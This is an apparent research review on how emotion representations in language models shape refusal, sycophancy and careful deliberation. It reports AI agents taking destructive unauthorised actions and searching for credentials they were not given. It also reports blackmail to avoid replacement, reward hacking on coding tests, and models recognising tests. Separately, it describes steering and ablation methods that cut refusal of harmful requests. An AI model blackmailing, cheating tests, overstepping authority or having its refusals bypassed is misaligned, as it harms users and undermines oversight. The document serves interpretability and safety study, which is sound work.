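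A small effect of warmth could exist on borderline requests but go undetected on blatant ones. Models refused more than 98% of Kuznetsov and colleagues' requests after a neutral passage, so few of those refusals may have been close enough for even a persuasive change of tone to reverse. In the 2026 persuasion study, the models sometimes agreed to discuss the substances they were asked about, so wording could more easily change their responses.

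The praise experiments included no harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, so the rise from 19% to 26% after a compliment could come from either leniency or reduced scrutiny.

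## How a model represents the user's mood and its own

In the persuasion experiments, the person in a good mood also judged the message. A language model, however, could represent a user's cheerfulness without any change in the emotion behind its own answer. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two emotions by taking readings at different points in conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Extracting the emotion vectors

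The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. Claude was not allowed to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through behaviour, speech and circumstances. Otherwise, a vector might have represented little more than the presence of a word.

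The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion *e* is a simple difference:

*v*(*e*) = average activations for stories about *e* − average activations for stories about all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. Some readings still varied for reasons unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. They found the directions that explained half of the variation in those activations and removed these directions from every vector. Most of their measurements come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

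Several checks suggest that the vectors track emotion. In a large collection of unrelated documents, each vector's highest readings were on passages that illustrated its emotion. The "desperate" vector directly made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. Messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog's death, raised the reading for that emotion.

The vectors also reproduce the two dimensions psychologists use to describe emotion, valence and arousal. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the vectors' main axis of variation correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second axis correlated with arousal at 0.66. Models other than Claude show a similar pattern. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating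 the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on a pretrained-only version of Google's Gemma 2 27B and found a valence correlation of 0.72. The arousal correlation was 0.67, but it appeared only in later layers and with the full list of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

This structure is weak evidence of anything like a mood. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's fixed token representations, before the model had processed any context, so part of the structure comes from the vocabulary alone. To learn whose emotion a reading reflects, researchers have to look at how it changes during a conversation.

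### The user's emotion and the answer's

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in a good answer. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency a coworker recommended. The researchers took one reading at the full stop near the end of the user's message and another at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the answer. The two sets of readings correlated only weakly (r = 0.11). The "loving" reading rose between the two points in all eight conversations, whatever the user's emotion.

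The model then wrote the first 20 tokens of each answer. Readings at the colon predicted the answer's emotion better (r = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). By the time Claude starts writing, its activations mostly reflect the emotion of the coming answer, which can differ from the user's.

The weak correlation partly reflects the choice of messages, which the researchers picked for the mismatch. None of the eight was a warm request for help. The results show that the model can represent the two emotions separately, but not how often it does so. The 0.11 correlation is also about the lowest that the other two would allow if all three came from the same readings, so the researchers may have calculated it from a different set. A correlation of 0.59 is still a substantial link between the user's emotion and the answer's.

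One of their transcripts is closer to a cheerful prompt. A user writes excitedly about getting to talk to an AI, and Claude answers warmly. The "happy" reading is high for both speakers, but the "calm" reading is near zero on the user's message and rises on the answer, which suggests that the pleasantness carried over without the excitement. However, the researchers found this example by searching for transcripts with high emotion readings, so it may not be typical.

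To study the two speakers separately, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI and gave each a random emotion, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy AI. From these dialogues they extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. For each emotion, the two vectors were nearly orthogonal, so activations can move along one with almost no movement along the other. The current-speaker vectors resembled the original ones from the stories. The same pattern appeared when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the AI, which suggests that the model uses the same vectors for whoever is speaking rather than a special set for its own character.

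The other-speaker vectors seem to include a reaction to that person's emotion. When the researchers steered with the vector for a frightened other speaker, Claude answered a plain greeting with reassurance. With the vector for an angry other speaker, it apologized. The valence of the other speaker's emotion had almost no relationship with the valence of the current-speaker emotions with the most similar vectors (r = 0.07), which suggests that Claude doesn't simply catch the other speaker's mood. For example, the vector for a proud other speaker was closest to "amazed", and the vector for a loving one was closest to "grief-stricken". Arousal was negatively correlated (r = −0.47), so excitement in one speaker tended to go with calmer emotions in the other.

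These last results are evidence against simple mood contagion, but they measure angles between vectors, and the similarities were small, at most about 0.36 in the published examples. Claude wrote the dialogues, so they may contain its assumptions about how people react to each other.

### A cheerful message about an overdose

Another test by Sofroniew and colleagues varies the danger while keeping the tone almost constant. A user writes that they feel really great, that they have taken a dose of Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) and that their pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. Only the dose changes, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg.

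In the early layers, changing the dose did not clearly affect the emotion readings. In the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose. The difference was largest at the colon before the answer. In a similar message about back pain, Sofroniew and colleagues found that larger doses raised the "afraid" reading and lowered the "calm" one.

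So a cheerful tone did not stop the model from representing the danger or preparing an answer with a fitting emotion. But the test does not rule out an effect of tone, because the researchers did not try the 8,000 mg message in a flat tone. Without the cheerfulness, the "terrified" reading might have been higher, or it might have been lower, since feeling wonderful after an overdose suggests that the user is unaware of the risk. The danger is also unusually easy to recognise, because it depends on a single number. A request from someone who hides a plan to hurt another person would be a harder test.

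In a second example, a pleasant context did carry over into the answer. A user who has been married for ten years says that things have been "really good" lately in one version of the prompt and "really hard" in the other. Both versions then describe an anniversary party in the same words and ask what to do. In the late layers, the "happy" reading stayed higher in the "really good" version throughout the shared description, and it was substantially higher at the colon.

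The word "good" sets a tone, but it also gives the model information about the marriage. It would be sensible to congratulate the first couple and respond more carefully to the second. The two examples are compatible if the reading at the colon reflects the emotion the whole situation calls for. In that case, a cheerful greeting before a harmful request should have little effect once the model has recognised the harm. Testing this would require changing the greeting while keeping the facts the same, which neither example does.

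The content of a harmful request can itself raise a model's reading for an unpleasant emotion while the model is deciding what to do. In one transcript, a user describes a mobile game whose young, lower-income players spend heavily on chance-based features, and asks how to maximise their engagement. The "angry" reading stayed high while Claude listed the possible harms in its deliberation. It was somewhat lower during the refusal and much lower when Claude offered to help with something else. The transcript does not show that the anger representation caused the refusal, and the researchers did not repeat the request in a friendlier tone.

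### Warm questions and anxious answers

Warmth towards the model itself does not always produce pleasant answers. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They asked the models about their past, work and relationships, and then gave them the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21. The interviewer used one of four styles, with 25 sessions for each. The interviewer offered reassurance and trust in the warm style, reflected and reframed each answer in the cognitive therapy style, and declined to engage with feelings in the boundary style.

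| Interviewer's style | Average anxiety score | Sessions with moderate or severe scores |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Boundary | 0.00 | 0% |

The warm sessions did not have the lowest anxiety scores, which suggests that warm wording does not simply make a model's answers more cheerful. More likely, a caring therapist's questions lead the model to play the client, and therapy clients usually have problems to talk about. The models named the questionnaire correctly in every session, so failure to recognise it does not explain the differences in scores. Claude, which Khadangi and colleagues tested separately, repeatedly declined to play the client.

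The scores are based on what the models wrote, and the researchers did not measure the models' activations. The effect of warmth was also inconsistent. In another experiment of 200 sessions, the researchers counted themes such as shame, constraint and fear of replacement in the models' answers. With a warmer interviewer, these themes were slightly less common overall, though that difference could be due to chance, and far less common in Gemini's answers. The therapy study is therefore good evidence that a user's warmth need not lead to positive self-descriptions, but it does not show that warmth generally leads to distress.

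### A pleasant request or a model in a good mood

Representations of pleasant emotions can change what Claude chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Scores tended to rise with an activity's "blissful" reading (r = 0.71) and fall with its "hostile" reading (r = −0.74).

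The researchers then steered the model while it processed the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised their scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that the model would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and about 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation between each emotion and the model's choices (r = 0.85).

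This is causal evidence that valence affects the model's choices. However, the researchers added the pleasantness to the description of an activity, whereas the psychologists in the human experiments kept the source of the good mood separate from the message. The steering experiment is therefore more like making a bad proposal sound appealing than like cheering up the person judging it.

The strength of the steering also complicates the result. When the researchers asked Claude to describe what helping with the fraud was like, it still refused under weak "blissful" steering (0.1 times the typical size of the activations). At 0.3, Claude called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and seemed to have lost track of the fraud. The choice experiment used 0.5, so part of the 212-point gain may have come from the model misreading the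 activities. The answer at 0.3 is better evidence of reduced scrutiny, because the model still named the fraud but described it as something good. No result in the study suggests that a friendly message could move the activations that far. Even with a gain of 212 points, the fraud would still rank well below formatting tables.

A good mood also has to last long enough to affect the next judgement. To look for a lasting state, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a speaker expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. They trained a classifier to identify the speaker's emotion from the model's activations. It chose correctly among 15 emotions 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue; chance was about 7%. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of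 the generated dialogues.

The researchers could not rule out a lasting state that is harder to detect. The model may store emotional information with the earlier text and retrieve it when needed. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that open models can use information stored in this way. They had each model describe visits to two zones with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7". They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering it towards pleasant or unpleasant emotion only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched steering off and had the model choose which zone to continue in.

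The text was identical in every condition, so steering could affect the later choice only through the model's stored intermediate results (its "KV cache"). In five of the seven models, pleasant steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Valence can therefore influence a later decision without changing the text.

But the stored valence seems to belong to the zone rather than the model. Steering affected the model's own choice about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visits. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. Steering also affected the model's predictions about a person who had visited neither zone. A hidden preference for a pleasant place is more like the place having a good reputation than the model being in a good mood.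 If ordinary friendly text leaves similar traces, the pleasantness of a greeting might attach to the user or the topic, and would affect a later request only if the model connected the request with either.

### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their findings as evidence of "functional emotions". They mean that a model can express itself and behave as a person might under the influence of an emotion, and that its internal representations of emotion concepts help produce this behaviour. Their evidence includes the effects of steering these representations on Claude's choices, sycophancy, blackmail and cheating in programming tests. The term does not imply that the model feels anything, or that the mechanism resembles the one in a human brain. It also does not imply a single point of view, since the model uses the same representations for the user, the assistant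 and characters in a story.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even this is too strong a claim. They say emotions serve two functions in people: they help people interpret a situation, and they change how people process it. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They accept that Claude's representations partly serve the first function but see no evidence of the second. They think the vectors may be learned concepts that influence the output in the same way as any other part of the context.

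This objection matters for the scrutiny claim because the human finding is about how people process information. A model could represent happiness and write a cheerful answer while examining the request just as closely.

The argument against a change in processing is less convincing. Goldenberg and Gross conclude that a model's attention does not narrow, because the model performs the same fixed sequence of computations each time. But the weight these models give to each earlier word depends on the activations, which an emotion vector changes. The vector could therefore change which parts of a request have the most influence without changing the sequence of computations. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain their choice experiment, with some components of the model giving more weight to an option when its emotion readings are pleasant.

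Goldenberg and Gross also say that Claude's representations do not shift its motivation. In an experiment on a different model, OLMo-2-32B, Berg and Kaiser gave the model a tool that removed any steering in place, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering, compared with 4–5% under pleasant steering and about 7% under steering in a random direction. This looks more like a change in motivation than a change in wording alone, but the experiment did not measure how carefully the model examined requests.

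## How emotion representations change the chance of refusal

As Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024, adding the refusal direction makes a chat model refuse harmless requests. They could also switch refusal off by removing the direction, which is a model's average activation over 128 harmful instructions minus its average over 128 harmless ones. To remove it, they subtracted the part of every activation that lay along it:

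*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

Here *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and *x* · *r* is how far the activation *x* extends along it. After the direction was removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered most of them. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) later replicated this, cutting refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so the direction controls most refusals but not all.

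Researchers have since found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to find several directions that affect refusal independently of one another. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, report that any one of several directions is enough to control the refusals that come from safety training. But when the model was instructed to refuse everything, even five directions together could not reliably control its refusals.

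*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions in a model's activations for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime or to answer an unanswerable question. The directions differed considerably, yet adding any of them to the activations raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. An emotion direction might likewise make the model stricter or more lenient with every request.

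### Finding a valence axis and an arousal axis

Sun and colleagues tested whether emotion directions affect refusal, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 211,225 texts labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. To find each emotion's direction, they averaged the model's activations on texts with only that label and subtracted the average on neutral texts. They also asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to +1. Joy scored 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, while sadness scored −0.80 and −0.60.

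Next, they found the main patterns of variation among the 27 emotion vectors and combined these patterns to match the ratings as closely as possible. This gave one direction for valence and another, at right angles to it, for arousal. The emotions' positions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but the researchers had fitted the directions to those same ratings. On 44,728 English words that people had rated, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and at most 0.23 for arousal. Arousal depends on context, so single words are a poor guide to it, but it is still less certain that the second direction represents arousal than that the first represents valence.

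The choice of emotions adds to this doubt. Llama rated only sadness and disappointment below zero on arousal, and the list has no word for calm or contentment. The low end of the arousal axis may therefore be closer to gloom than to calm, so results from that end are weak evidence about the effect of a quiet, friendly prompt.

### Steering refusal with valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues added each axis to the activations at every layer and token, varying the strength. They used a second model, WildGuard, to classify whether each answer was a refusal. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from XSTest and a similar set, OKTest.

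On XSTest, pushing towards positive valence lowered refusals from 8% to 2%, and an equally strong push towards negative valence raised them to 55%. These requests were harmless, so the drop in refusals was an improvement. Valence had less consistent effects on the other two sets, so the XSTest result doesn't show that positive valence makes a model comply with harmful requests.

Raising arousal reduced refusals on all three sets, and lowering it increased them. At the strongest setting, raising arousal cut refusals on HarmBench from 87% to 5%. Disturbing the model in random directions changed the rates by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.

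However, much of the text at the strongest setting was abnormal for the model, and a broken answer can count as "not a refusal" without helping anyone. The milder settings and the Qwen models give a better idea of the effect:

| Model | Push towards high arousal | Refusal on HarmBench | Abnormal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 86.5% | Under 2% |
| | 0.10 | 82.5% | Under 2% |
| | 0.30 | 59.5% | No figure |
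| | 0.45 | About 5% | 29–71% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 89.5% | 2.0% |
| | 1.00 | 87.0% | 4.5% |
| | 3.00 | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 89.5% | 1.0% |
| | 1.00 | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| | 3.00 | 67.0% | 0.5% |

(The range of 29–71% covers arousal steering at that strength in either direction.)

The Qwen3-14B result is the most convincing because the refusal rate fell by 22.5 percentage points while the output stayed almost entirely normal. The drop was much smaller than in Llama, where the rate fell to 5%, and required an intervention nearly seven times as large.

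Lowering arousal made Llama refuse more requests and made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. At the strongest setting, it refused about 94% of HarmBench requests and 86% of the harmless requests in both OKTest and XSTest. Sensitivity (*d*′) fell from about 1.9 on OKTest and 2.5 on XSTest to about 0.5 on both. This comparison is rough because the harmful and harmless requests were not matched and many answers were abnormal. Still, the clearest drop in sensitivity came from pushing the model towards gloom rather than cheerfulness.

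Arousal may not be the cause of these effects. When the model continued neutral stories and answered neutral questions, a strong push along the arousal axis raised the arousal of its writing by 0.50 on a five-point scale, and an equally strong push towards positive valence raised it by 0.49. Only the push along the arousal axis consistently reduced refusal, which suggests that higher-arousal writing is not enough to reduce it.

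Sun and colleagues also steered with individual emotion vectors, which is closer to giving the model a happy mood. Adding the joy vector raised refusals on HarmBench from 86.5% to 91.5% at a strength of 0.10 and to 95.5% at 0.30. Excitement raised them to 93.8% at 0.30, although it is pleasant and has the highest arousal rating on the list. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness also raised refusals.

The researchers say mixed effects are expected because each emotion combines valence and arousal. That doesn't explain why excitement made the model refuse more. A more likely reason is that every emotion vector contains whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average of the vectors to remove this shared part before they fitted the axes. If the shared part increases refusal, a cheerful message's emotional content could make refusal more likely while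 its liveliness makes refusal less likely.

### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues propose that emotion directions affect refusal through lexical mediation, in which steering changes how likely the model is to use words characteristic of refusals or compliant answers. Llama's refusals are highly predictable, with "I can't" appearing in 77.1% of them and in none of its compliant answers. "Here" appeared in 19.1% of the compliant answers.

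A model chooses its next word by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for each word, and words whose vectors match better get higher scores. If *a* is a steering axis, α the strength of the push and *u* a word's vector, then the push directly changes the word's score by

α(*a* · *u*)

Words like "Here" would gain on words like "can't" if their vectors lay further along the axis.

Three kinds of evidence support this explanation, the first of which is how the model's answers begin. Without steering, refusal words had an average probability of 89.6% at the start of Llama's answers to HarmBench requests. Steering towards high arousal by 0.30 lowered this to 65.4%, and the refusal rate fell by a similar amount, from 86.5% to 59.5%. But the two figures would fall together whatever caused the model to comply, even if the emotional tone of the words had no influence.

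The second kind of evidence comes from freezing token scores. The researchers picked 21 tokens (words or word pieces) that separate refusals from compliant answers. They recorded each token's score at the start of an answer, then held it at that value while the model wrote the rest. Without any steering, this lowered the refusal rate from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing the scores of 21 random tokens left the rate at 86.5%.

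This shows that refusals depend on these words, but the effect is partly trivial because "can't" is an unlikely first word, and freezing its score at the start makes the model less likely to write "I can't". Random tokens are a weak control because most of them would rarely appear in an answer anyway, so freezing 21 other words that are as common as these would be a fairer comparison. Freezing the scores may also have garbled some answers, so a refusal rate of 26% doesn't necessarily mean that the model helped in the other 74% of cases.

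Steering had a larger effect when Sun and colleagues froze the words' scores, although they also report that freezing made the effect collapse. A slight push towards low arousal raised refusals by 3.5 points with normal scores (from 86.5% to 90.0%) and by 18 points with frozen ones (from 26.0% to 44.0%). Some of the effect may still have passed through the frozen words, if steering had changed their scores before the researchers recorded them. But the test does not show that steering works mainly through these words.

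The third kind of evidence is the position of the words' vectors on the emotion axes. Refusal words averaged −0.011 on the valence axis and −0.007 on the arousal axis, while compliant words averaged +0.012 and about 0. These differences are in the predicted direction but tiny. A push of 0.30 at each of Llama's 32 layers, multiplied by the arousal gap of 0.007, gives a direct change of about 0.07 in the balance between the two groups of words, while the measured change was 5.63. This estimate ignores the rescaling that the model applies before it scores words, and the axes vary somewhat between layers, but these are unlikely to explain an eightyfold difference. Most of the effect probably arises indirectly, as later layers process the altered activations. This could affect word choice, the judgement of harm or both.

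The words also differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. If their positions explained the results, valence should have controlled refusal more reliably than arousal, but arousal was more reliable.

Lexical mediation also doesn't fully explain the results on sycophancy. On a test of political opinions, Llama agreed with the user's stated view 78% of the time. Steering it toward higher arousal raised this to 84%, and steering it toward lower arousal reduced it to 61%. The test was multiple-choice, so agreeing with the user did not depend on opening with a cheerful word like "sure". Steering toward higher arousal seems to have made the model more agreeable in general. Sun and colleagues do not claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism, and the evidence suggests that it is at most part of the explanation.

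### Refusing less without seeing less harm

If lexical mediation is even partly right, a cheerful tone could make a model refuse less without changing how it judges the request. Other research suggests this is possible. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. To tell their effects apart, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction made the model answer "Certainly" about harmless requests. Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", even though it makes models refuse such requests.

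However, Zhao and colleagues count "No" as a refusal word, so the refusal direction might have favoured "No" regardless of how the model interpreted the request. In the comments on the blog post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that a true refusal means declining to answer, not answering "No". The post's author replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting refusal words. This reply gives some independent support to a lexical account of refusal, but not to the idea that emotion is involved.

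Sun and colleagues did not ask their steered models whether the requests were harmful. Researchers who do so should word the question two ways, so that "Certainly" means harmful in one version and harmless in the other. Otherwise, steering that only makes agreeable words more likely would look like a change in judgement.

Jailbreaks can interfere with a model's recognition of harm or with its refusal. According to *HARC*, successful prompts that told the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. Successful prompts that reworded the request did the reverse. A warm tone could act like the role-play if it only made the model more agreeable. If it made the request seem innocent, it would act more like the rewording, and only then would the model be scrutinizing the request less.

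In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant character. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although the steering direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction back at an early layer did not restore refusals, but adding it at two late layers raised them to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but fails to express it. Emotion steering might work similarly, since the refusal direction is also nearly at right angles (86.5°) to the plane of Sun and colleagues' valence and arousal axes.

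However, the steered model did not always help more when it refused less. Of its answers, 42% bypassed the refusal, while 56% were incoherent or gave only partial harmful information.

### What steering can show about ordinary prompts

Sun and colleagues tested only unpleasant emotional prompts. They put 15 short openings, such as "Your career is completely ruined", before the requests in their three test sets. Each opening shifted the model's activations towards negative valence and low arousal. The opening with the largest shift raised refusals by 30%. This increase must have come at least partly from harmless requests, because Llama already refused 86.5% of the harmful ones.

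The study did not test cheerful openings, so we can't conclude from it that they would lower refusals by a similar amount. Cheerful and sad openings might not have opposite effects, since adding the joy vector and adding the sadness vector both raised refusals. Sad news may also affect the answer through its content, as the user's anxiety seemed to do in the test by Miao and colleagues.

The size of the shift also suggests that the opening with the largest effect may owe much of that effect to something other than its position on the valence and arousal axes. This opening moved the activations by 0.11 along the valence axis and 0.07 along the arousal axis. Steering shifts the activations at every layer and for every word, including those in the model's answer, so even a strength of 0.10 is probably a much bigger intervention than the opening. Yet lowering arousal by 0.10 raised refusals on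 HarmBench by only 3.5 points. Results on harmless requests at the same strength would be a better comparison, because refusals of those requests have more room to rise.

Strong steering therefore shows that emotion representations can affect refusal, but not that a greeting changes them enough to do so. Miao and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of wording by estimating the shift that distressed wording causes, but their main results used steering 10 to 20 times that size.

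To study cheerful prompts, a researcher would measure how a greeting shifts the activations at each layer, then add that shift to the same requests without the greeting. If refusals fell as they did with the greeting, the shift would be enough to explain the effect. The researcher would also cancel the shift while keeping the greeting. If refusals then returned to normal, the greeting would be reducing refusals through that shift and not through what it reveals about the user.

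The steering results also show why such a test needs borderline requests. In Llama, raising arousal by 0.10 cut the odds of opening with a refusal word about ninefold on average, but refusals on HarmBench fell by only four percentage points because the odds of refusal were already very high or very low for most of those requests. If the model would refuse a request 75% of the time, the same change in the odds would lower that to 25%.

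## Positive emotion and deliberation before acting

Sun and colleagues ran their steering tests mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, which answers without writing out any reasoning first, so the tests could not show whether a pleasant emotion makes a model think less before it acts. The closest known parallel to the human finding comes from Anthropic, which found this effect in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It described the experiment in the model's April 2026 system card, a report on pre-release tests.

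### Steering just before a destructive action

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview as a coding agent, which carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The model sometimes did damage, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete or altering a live database when the user had only asked a question. Anthropic counted an action as destructive if it was hard or impossible to reverse and the user had either ruled it out or not properly authorised it. In these cases the model was still working on the user's task, but it continued despite obstacles that should have made it stop and check with the user.

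The researchers took records of real sessions that contained a destructive action, cut each one off just before that action, and had the model continue. When the model deliberated first, it was generally less likely to act destructively, apparently because deliberation drew attention to the risks.

Next, they steered the model while it continued. They tried a large set of directions, including emotion vectors and persona vectors, which represent character traits. Three groups had reliable effects:

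| Direction added | Examples | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful character traits | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Anthropic charts the sizes of these effects but gives no figures in the text. Each bar shows the difference between adding a direction and subtracting it. A large difference for "peaceful" could therefore arise mainly because subtracting that direction made the model more careful, whereas a friendly prompt could only add pleasantness.

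In sessions without steering, readings for pleasant emotions were higher, on average, just before a destructive action than just before harmless deliberation in similar sessions. Readings for unpleasant emotions and careful traits were lower. This is useful evidence because the differences arose naturally. But the two sets of sessions differed in whether the model was acting or deliberating, as well as in whether its behavior was harmful. Pleasant readings might therefore precede any confident action, including a harmless one.

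### Less scrutiny or more readiness to act

Every session in the steering test had led to a destructive action, so the test, like one that uses only harmful prompts, cannot distinguish reduced scrutiny from a general readiness to act.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 system card describes this problem in a later test. Models had to investigate a failing computer job, and the right decision was always to leave the machine in service. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly. To test whether peaceful steering only made the model readier to act, the Mythos Preview experiment would need sessions in which a similar action was authorised and safe. If that was the only effect, the model would take more of those safe actions too.

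The drop in deliberation is better evidence of reduced scrutiny, because the model would weigh the risks while deliberating. But the experiment does not establish that less deliberation caused the extra damage. Steering might have separately made destructive commands more likely and deliberation less likely. Researchers could check by making the model deliberate in every continuation, much as Bless and colleagues told their students to evaluate the arguments. If peaceful steering then had no effect on destructive actions, lost deliberation would explain the original result.

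The named emotions differ in arousal as well as valence. Peaceful and relaxed are pleasant and low in arousal, while frustration and paranoia are unpleasant and high in arousal. Anthropic describes the effect as one of valence, but its examples include no excited or joyful vector, which would help separate valence from arousal. The result may therefore not apply to an excited prompt.

This experiment also differs from a friendly request for help with a scam because the researchers changed the model's activations directly rather than the user's tone. The users' requests were also legitimate, so the model had no harmful request to refuse. A model may delete a file because it overlooked the consequences, but it may help a scammer despite recognising the harm.

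The early version that Anthropic studied also took destructive actions more often than the finished model did. Mythos Preview and its pretrained-only version had similar readings for most emotions, but readings for careful traits were higher after post-training. Anthropic thinks this increase may reflect training to deliberate before acting.

### Why a pleasant emotion might reduce deliberation

Anthropic found the effects of emotion somewhat unexpected. Its tentative explanation is that people in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to influence events. If the model has learned a similar pattern, unpleasant emotions would make it deliberate, which exposes the risks, while pleasant emotions would push it to act immediately.

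The mood-as-information account gives a different reason for the same result. A pleasant feeling signals that the situation is safe, so careful thought seems unnecessary. The two explanations lead to different predictions. Once a model has checked an action and found it safe, it should still hesitate if its sense of agency is reduced, but should go ahead if it had only received a warning signal. Telling the model that its "feeling" has an irrelevant cause should weaken the effect if the model treats the feeling as information, but the agency explanation gives no reason to expect that. Anthropic tested neither prediction.

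Another experiment in the system card links unpleasant emotion to refusal more directly. The researchers found a direction related to unsafe and risky code that was active in a session where the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. When they subtracted this direction, the model no longer considered searching for credentials and continued by ordinary means. Adding enough of it also reduced the searching, but the model often called the task unsafe and refused.

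Anthropic suggests that the direction represents both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it, and that the attitude triggers refusal when it is strong enough. The ten emotion vectors most similar to this direction were all unpleasant and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". If unpleasantness helps to trigger refusal, a pleasant emotion might make refusal less likely. However, the similarity was only about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction, so this is weak evidence.

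### Sycophancy, blackmail and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Pleasant emotions had more varied effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues first tested sycophancy in situations where the model could either give in to a user or maintain its position. Steering the model towards happy, loving or calm made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from these emotions made it less sycophantic but needlessly harsh.

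In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a dated, sealed painting. With the "loving" vector added, the model described the paintings as a gift. With the vector subtracted, it disputed the belief more bluntly than the unsteered model had.

The trade-off between sycophancy and harshness looks more like a change in leniency than in scrutiny. To check this, the researchers would also need to include users whose surprising claims are true and see whether a loving model agrees with true and false claims alike.

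In the blackmail test, the model manages email for a fictional company. It learns that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In the cheating test, it has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. The model can admit this or exploit a flaw in the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

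| Behaviour | Steering strength | No steering | Towards calm | Away from calm | Towards desperate | Away from desperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 0.05 | 22% | 0% | 66% | 72% | 0% |
| Cheating on one task | 0.05 | 30% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cheating on all seven tasks | 0.10 | No figure | About 10% | About 65% | About 70% | About 5% |

Here, steering the model toward calm made it behave much better, even at a strength of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the experiment on Claude's preferred activities. Emotion vectors can therefore have large effects without steering strong enough to make the model misread its task.

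All the blackmail rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 runs per setting. With that many runs, the difference between 66% and 72% could easily be chance, but the fall from 22% to 0% probably isn't. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model because the finished one recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

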